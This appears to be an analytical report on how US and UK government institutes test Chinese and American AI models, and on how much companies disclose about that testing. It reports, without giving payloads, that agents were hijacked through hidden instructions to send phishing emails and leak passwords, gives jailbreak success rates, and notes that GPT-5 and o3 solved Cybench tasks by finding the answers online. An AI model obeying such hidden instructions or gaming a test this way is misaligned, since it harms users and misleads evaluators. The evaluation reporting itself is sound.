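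The September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost.

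The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were 12 times more likely than those built on the leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers.

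Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His conclusion is fair for the closed American models but weaker for gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that people can download, as they can DeepSeek's. In a table CAISI published in December, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including bug-fixing (54.8% against 42.6%), and lost on the two hacking tests.

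The 8% figure also makes American safeguards look stronger than government testers had found them to be. CAISI got it with a widely known jailbreak. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed government attacks on Claude's filters and ChatGPT Agent, some of which were tailored to their targets. The findings are compatible because standard and tailored attacks measure different things, but CAISI published its own numbers only for the comparison in which the American models did well.

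### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month. Moonshot had said the model could use software tools 200 to 300 times in a row without losing track of its goal. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and programming with tools. Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to GPT-5 in mathematics and science, and higher on one of the two mathematics tests.

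CAISI's scores are easiest to compare with the developers' on SWE-bench Verified, a public bug-fixing benchmark, because all four companies in the table reported a score for it when they launched their models.

| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | 11.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | 5.8 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | 15.1 points |
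| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.0% | 54.8% | 11.2 points |

CAISI's scores are lower for every model, including the American ones. The centre has since noted that it tends to score lower than other testers on this benchmark, probably because of differences in its instructions to the model, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the limit on tokens. These differences therefore explain most of the shortfall, and the lower scores alone are not evidence that Moonshot's 71.3% is inflated. But the gap between the models is wider in CAISI's results, where Kimi was 6.8 points behind GPT-5, compared with 3.6 points by the companies' own figures.

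The settings matter much less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the model answers without tools. Moonshot reported 84.5% and CAISI 83.8%.

CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English, and almost never in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would therefore have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had expanded its question set since September and warned against comparing the scores with those in the earlier report.

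### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The clearest disagreement between CAISI and a Chinese developer is over DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to CAISI (2026), the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by DeepSeek's own figures. Those models were about two months old. CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
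|---|---|---|---|
| Hard capture-the-flag tasks | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience: science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, so DeepSeek's claim holds there. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests, none of which DeepSeek included in its report.

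The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain it, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

There are two possible reasons why V4 Pro does worse on CAISI's tests. One is that developers train models on public benchmarks or very similar material, so the models do less well on questions they could not have seen. The software engineering results offer a rough check. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The other possible reason is that V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. The capture-the-flag results support this, because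 CAISI took those tasks from a public training platform and V4 Pro still did badly on them. Outsiders can't settle the question while PortBench is private.

CAISI calculated the eight-month figure using item response theory, a method from exam marking. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all recorded successes and failures, giving equal weight to five subject areas, and converted θ to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

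V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro should therefore succeed about 24% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 82%. CAISI converts the score into months by comparing it with the scores and release dates of earlier American models.

The method's weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score for all subjects. V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in hacking, so its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. V4 Pro's 32% in hacking is also less certain than the other results, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

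UK AISI also measured V4 Pro and estimated that it trailed closed models by four to seven months on hacking. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, but across five subjects rather than one. Both institutes place V4 Pro well behind where DeepSeek placed it.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than its American equivalent. The V4 Pro report has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship.

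### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two more reports appeared after officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, but CAISI must have finished it later, since it cites Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July.

In this report CAISI compared the developer's claims with its own results, section by section. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model for coding, with abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right. Its data conflict with the second, because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, far below even the older Opus 4.6, although CAISI and Z.ai used different tests. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so everything CAISI reported on those subjects was new.

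- **Hacking.** CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Across all subjects it was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This is the same pattern as with V4 Pro, where the lag on hacking was shorter than the overall lag.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks took control of the model. It held out longer against automated attacks than other open-weight models, but less long than the American ones.
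- **Safeguards.** It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It never refused to build working attacks on known flaws when the task did not sound malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The safeguard comparison is unavoidably uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters customers encounter and the Chinese models with no added filters, because people who run the Chinese models on their own machines would have none. The results fairly describe the downloaded model but may not apply to the service Z.ai hosts. CAISI also warned that anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals.

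The report also shows how much a prompt can affect scores. CAISI used the short set of formatting instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems. Without them, scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than many of the gaps between leading models on these tests.

The second July report, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's promised deadline for publishing the weights. Readers therefore had a government assessment before anyone could download the model, which has seldom happened with an American release.

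Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the range once in ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

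The institutes called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. When ExploitBench was repeated on GLM-5.2, the score differed slightly from the 21.4% in CAISI's own earlier report.

### What is public about American models

CAISI appears to have published no report devoted to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Microsoft since the two joint reports of 2024. Public information about its tests of American models comes from the companies, from posts about test methods, and from its evaluations of Chinese models, which include American models for comparison.

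| American model | What is public of CAISI's results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Full reports | The institutes |
| ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 filters | Types of weakness, not separated from UK AISI's findings | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | No results from the pre-release tests; later scores as a yardstick | OpenAI, CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | A short summary of the hacking tests; later scores as a yardstick | OpenAI, CAISI |
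| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Scores as a yardstick | CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | – |

The posts on methods contain some unflattering results. In one, CAISI described hijacking tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated offices, banks and travel services from researchers at ETH Zurich. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one the testers wrote succeeded 81%. In another, CAISI reported that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks by finding the answers on the internet three times, and o3 once. None of the Chinese models in that study did so.

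The scores for comparison models are more valuable than their place in the reports suggests. For example, CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview are in the last pages of its GLM-5.2 report.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| Hard capture-the-flag tasks | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
| PortBench | 80.1% | 78.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |

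CAISI ran these tests with the companies' outer filters switched off. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on capture-the-flag tasks, as they had in UK AISI's tests, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into attacks, as Epoch AI had concluded. These results help settle a two-month debate over whether GPT-5.5 was as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. CAISI did not comment on the debate or identify which checkpoint of Mythos Preview it had used.

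The scores can't be used to check OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5, however, because it compares GPT-5.5 with earlier OpenAI models, which CAISI left out of its table. The scores also don't include biology tests or a judgement on whether any model has reached a developer's threshold.

### Reasons for withholding results

The White House has not explained the June order in any detail. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave it, and that some in the administration thought the president's new testing process duplicated CAISI's work. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

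There are plausible reasons for secrecy. Some of the testing may be classified. Companies might share less about unreleased models and known weaknesses if they expected them to appear in a public report. A detailed account of a successful attack would also help criminals repeat it.

These reasons justify withholding methods and details much better than withholding scores. CAISI published nine scores for Mythos Preview, a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release, and nobody appears to have suggested that this helped an attacker. UK AISI, which faces the same problems of secrecy and commercial trust, published success rates for the same model within a week of its announcement. Confidentiality is a stronger argument before a release, when a company has not yet told its competitors what it has built.

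CAISI's small budget may also matter. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. A small team that tests dozens of models might reasonably spend little time writing reports, but CAISI has written five on Chinese models.

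### Whether selective publication is political

Transformer's article discusses the June order alongside two earlier decisions. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the centre, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the section of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, now that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Others said that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

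The published record partly supports the critics. Since 2024, every report CAISI has devoted to a named model has been about a Chinese one, and CAISI released the first alongside a cabinet secretary's statement about American dominance. The reports show how often DeepSeek's safeguards fail but include almost nothing about how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's do.

The suspicion that CAISI slants its numbers has less support. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent, that public attacks could not hijack GLM-5.2, and that GPT-5 had looked up answers. Its SWE-bench Verified scores are lower than the developers' own for both American and Chinese models. Its choice of subjects also has an ordinary explanation, because the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish on Chinese models. But the plan is a political document, and an administration that wanted reports on American models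 could ask for them.

Members of Congress from both parties have asked for more publication, for different reasons. In a June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and asked that it be allowed to publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on content manipulation by Chinese models. The published reports are consistent with his complaint, since CAISI measured Communist Party narratives in September and December 2025 but included no results on them in its three 2026 reports. This omission suggests that the centre's purpose is not simply to embarrass Chinese developers.

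The dispute now extends to the rules for testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that congressional Democrats pressed the White House in October to release its voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to hand over the most important ones.

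## Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft: what their documents say about government tests

CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but appears to have published no report devoted to any of their models. Readers therefore depend mostly on what the companies choose to disclose, and they may disclose little. In 2025, for example, Google took five months to confirm that a government institute had tested its best model.

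### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge of public transparency. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, pointed to similar promises Google had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

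The table shows what Google then disclosed about testing. The April entries come from PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 April | It had published no card because the release was "experimental" |
| 9 April | It had tested the model internally; it did not answer questions about UK AISI |
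| 16 April | A model card, with no mention of outside testing |
| 28 April | An updated card that mentioned "third party external testers" without identifying them |
| 27 June | A fuller report on the model |
| 29 August | UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, the company had removed that promise from the card's introduction but left in a promise to publish one detailed technical report per model family once the 2.5 models were generally available.

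Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Bankston saw two possible explanations for the thin card. Either Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it had finished them but now withheld results until a model reached all users. Google's wording in the card fits the second explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the first. Either way, people used the model for about three months before they could read the fuller report.

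In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". In their letter, they objected to the lack of detail about outside tests and to Google's refusal to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's models undergo safety checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

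That answered little beyond the lawmakers' narrowest question. The spokesperson did not say whether UK AISI had tested the model before its release, which risks it had examined or what it had found. In the terms used for other models, the outcome is "developer only". In similar cases, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had already described some of the institutes' findings or would soon do so.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

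Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card and a longer safety report in November 2025, the month of the release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained "more essential information" than its earlier ones.

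A reader commenting on thezvi's blog welcomed the prompt publication but could not understand why Google had not named its outside testers. The reader argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts that Google reported. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named some of them in a post about its partnership with UK AISI. It listed three private organisations, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3.

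Google's later updates were often brief. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, Google ran the tests in its safety framework but published only a quick summary, according to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google reported that the model had reached no new "alert" thresholds, which are early warning levels below the ones that matter most. It also reported gains on AI research tasks without giving details. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a Google DeepMind card from August 2026, refers readers to the previous model's card for more about known limitations and acceptable uses.

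That same month, Google announced a test and named both the government institute and the type of model involved. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations would run confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside a cryptographic "box". The box keeps the test questions from leaking, so nobody can later train a model to do well on them, which is a weakness of public benchmarks. But Flash-Lite models are Google's small, cheap models, so the pilot will provide more evidence about the method than about the most dangerous capabilities of Google's models.

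Google handled its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, more cautiously. At the end of September 2026 it announced that it would give the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first. It also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News. AFP did not report which agency would test the model, but it could be CAISI, or the National Security Agency under the classified process that the White House set up in the summer.

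Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to more than 90 pages. It has a general section on independent external testing and separate ones for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation, each about a page long. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has no section on external testing, although the most serious flaws UK AISI had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

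### Grok, Llama and Microsoft's models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after releasing the model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) the company reported tests of the two versions its customers were using, one for consumers and one for businesses. It also cited third-party testing of the model's hacking ability.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports that outside evaluators tested an early snapshot of the model. As with UK AISI's first results on Claude Mythos Preview, the released version may have been stronger than the one tested. xAI signed its agreement with CAISI four weeks after the card came out, so any tests under that agreement could only inform later cards.

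Meta released its Llama models as open weights, so the institutes could test them without waiting for the company. They used Llama 3.1 for their joint pilot in 2024. Meta was not among the three companies that signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026.

Microsoft develops its own models and has also tested OpenAI's. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, lists Microsoft among the outside testers of OpenAI's models. Its team examined frontier harms, content safety, and psychological and social harms. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is a less independent tester than a government institute would be.

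The same comparison describes government tests but gives no results from them. It lists CAISI as a tester of hacking, biological and chemical capabilities and of safeguards, and lists UK AISI for the same areas plus attempts to break the safeguards. It also gives the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release, between two and three weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 card did not give the hours UK AISI or CAISI spent.

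UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two years of the institute's tests to describe how the most advanced AI systems are changing. A trend across the field can't confirm or contradict what one company wrote about one model, so the report is of little help in checking a Gemini or Grok system card.

### Two attempts to score the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey until 3 June. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

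The risk assessment area comes closest to government testing. Its six indicators include outside testing before release, independent review of a company's safety evaluations, and the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute ranked OpenAI first in this area, crediting its broad tests and its work with a range of outside testers.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) measured how much readers could learn from a company's account of its own chemical and biological tests. They used STREAM, a reporting checklist that all three had helped to write. It has 28 items, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The items include the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in place and human experts' scores.

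They applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and all three authors then settled the differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies before finishing. The last column of the table gives the best result for any single test in each report, counting items the company fully or partly met.

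| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, risk assessment | STREAM, best-reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 11 of 23 items |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 11 of 20 items |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | 5 of 19 items |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | Not scored |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not scored |

Google is level with OpenAI and Anthropic on risk assessment but far behind them on STREAM. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because Reed and colleagues scored a June 2025 report and Google has since published longer ones. The scoring also differs. STREAM scores only what is in the public report, whereas a company can raise its Index grade by running good tests and describing them in the survey, which has six questions on outside testing, even if its model card barely mentions them.

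Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of a virology test than the model did. Google did report margins of error for its virology score, unlike the other two companies.

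OpenAI's report also had a gap. On the easier version of the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, which the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not judge how hard they were. None of the three companies had said what result would have changed its conclusion.

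Neither study measures government testing directly. The Index combines it with five other indicators, and its evidence predates Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Its information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the overall grade partly reflects agreement with the graders. xAI did not answer the survey, and some of its low grade may reflect missing information. Even so, the Index's criticism that xAI had provided no data on AI research abilities fits the Grok 4.20 card, in which the company assessed dangerous capabilities only in weapons, hacking and manipulation.

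The STREAM study covers three reports, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, which made up most of the institutes' published work in 2025. Reed and colleagues noted that some other companies had published no report on their best model, or too little on chemical and biological tests to be worth scoring. Google was therefore among the more open companies, even if its score was low.

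### Whether naming a government tester helps

A sentence that only mentions a government tester gives readers almost no evidence about a model's safety, because the company could write the same sentence whatever the tester had found. Anthropic's sentence about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 was accurate, but it did not mention that a jailbreak built for the model's predecessor still worked. Google's statement about Gemini 2.5 would be true whether UK AISI had found nothing or had broken every safeguard.

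In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, the essayist Samadi argues that a system card becomes serious when an outside reader can trace a path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the protections, and finally to the remaining risk. A bare mention of UK AISI gives the reader no measurement to start from.

Naming government testers in a system card has some value because it tells the public that a government had access, and the institute could object if that were false. It also gives journalists and legislators someone to ask, although an institute that keeps its results private may not answer. If a company names its government testers every time, readers can take their absence from a later card as a warning. Readers of Google's early 2025 cards had no such baseline, so they could not tell whether UK AISI had tested a model.

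Reed and colleagues counted an item as met if the company explained that a missing detail was too sensitive to publish and a third party had vouched for it. This suggests that even a short mention of a government test could be useful if the institute vouched for something specific, such as the version tested or whether it agreed with the company's rating. Government institutes are well placed to do this because they can see secret material and have no product to sell. Google's August statement included no such specific assurance.

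### The companies' case for short cards

Google's main defence is that a model card was never meant to include everything. It describes its cards as "essential information", and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page directs readers to its safety reports for full results. The argument has become stronger as releases have multiplied. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated between January and early November 2026, many of them for small variants of existing models. Repeating 90 pages for each would not help readers, and a government institute could not test all the models in depth.

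The defence works only if the full report exists when people start using the model, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's other excuse in 2025, that the release was experimental, was even weaker, because the label made no difference to what someone could do with the model. PauseAI noted that the preview version, which got a card, was essentially the same model as the experimental version, which had none.

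Secrecy is a better reason, but it justifies only some of what the companies leave out. It can justify withholding test questions and attack methods, but not the tester's name, the test dates or the version tested. Reed and colleagues thought companies could fill some of the gaps simply by copying facts such as the number of questions from a benchmark's original paper.
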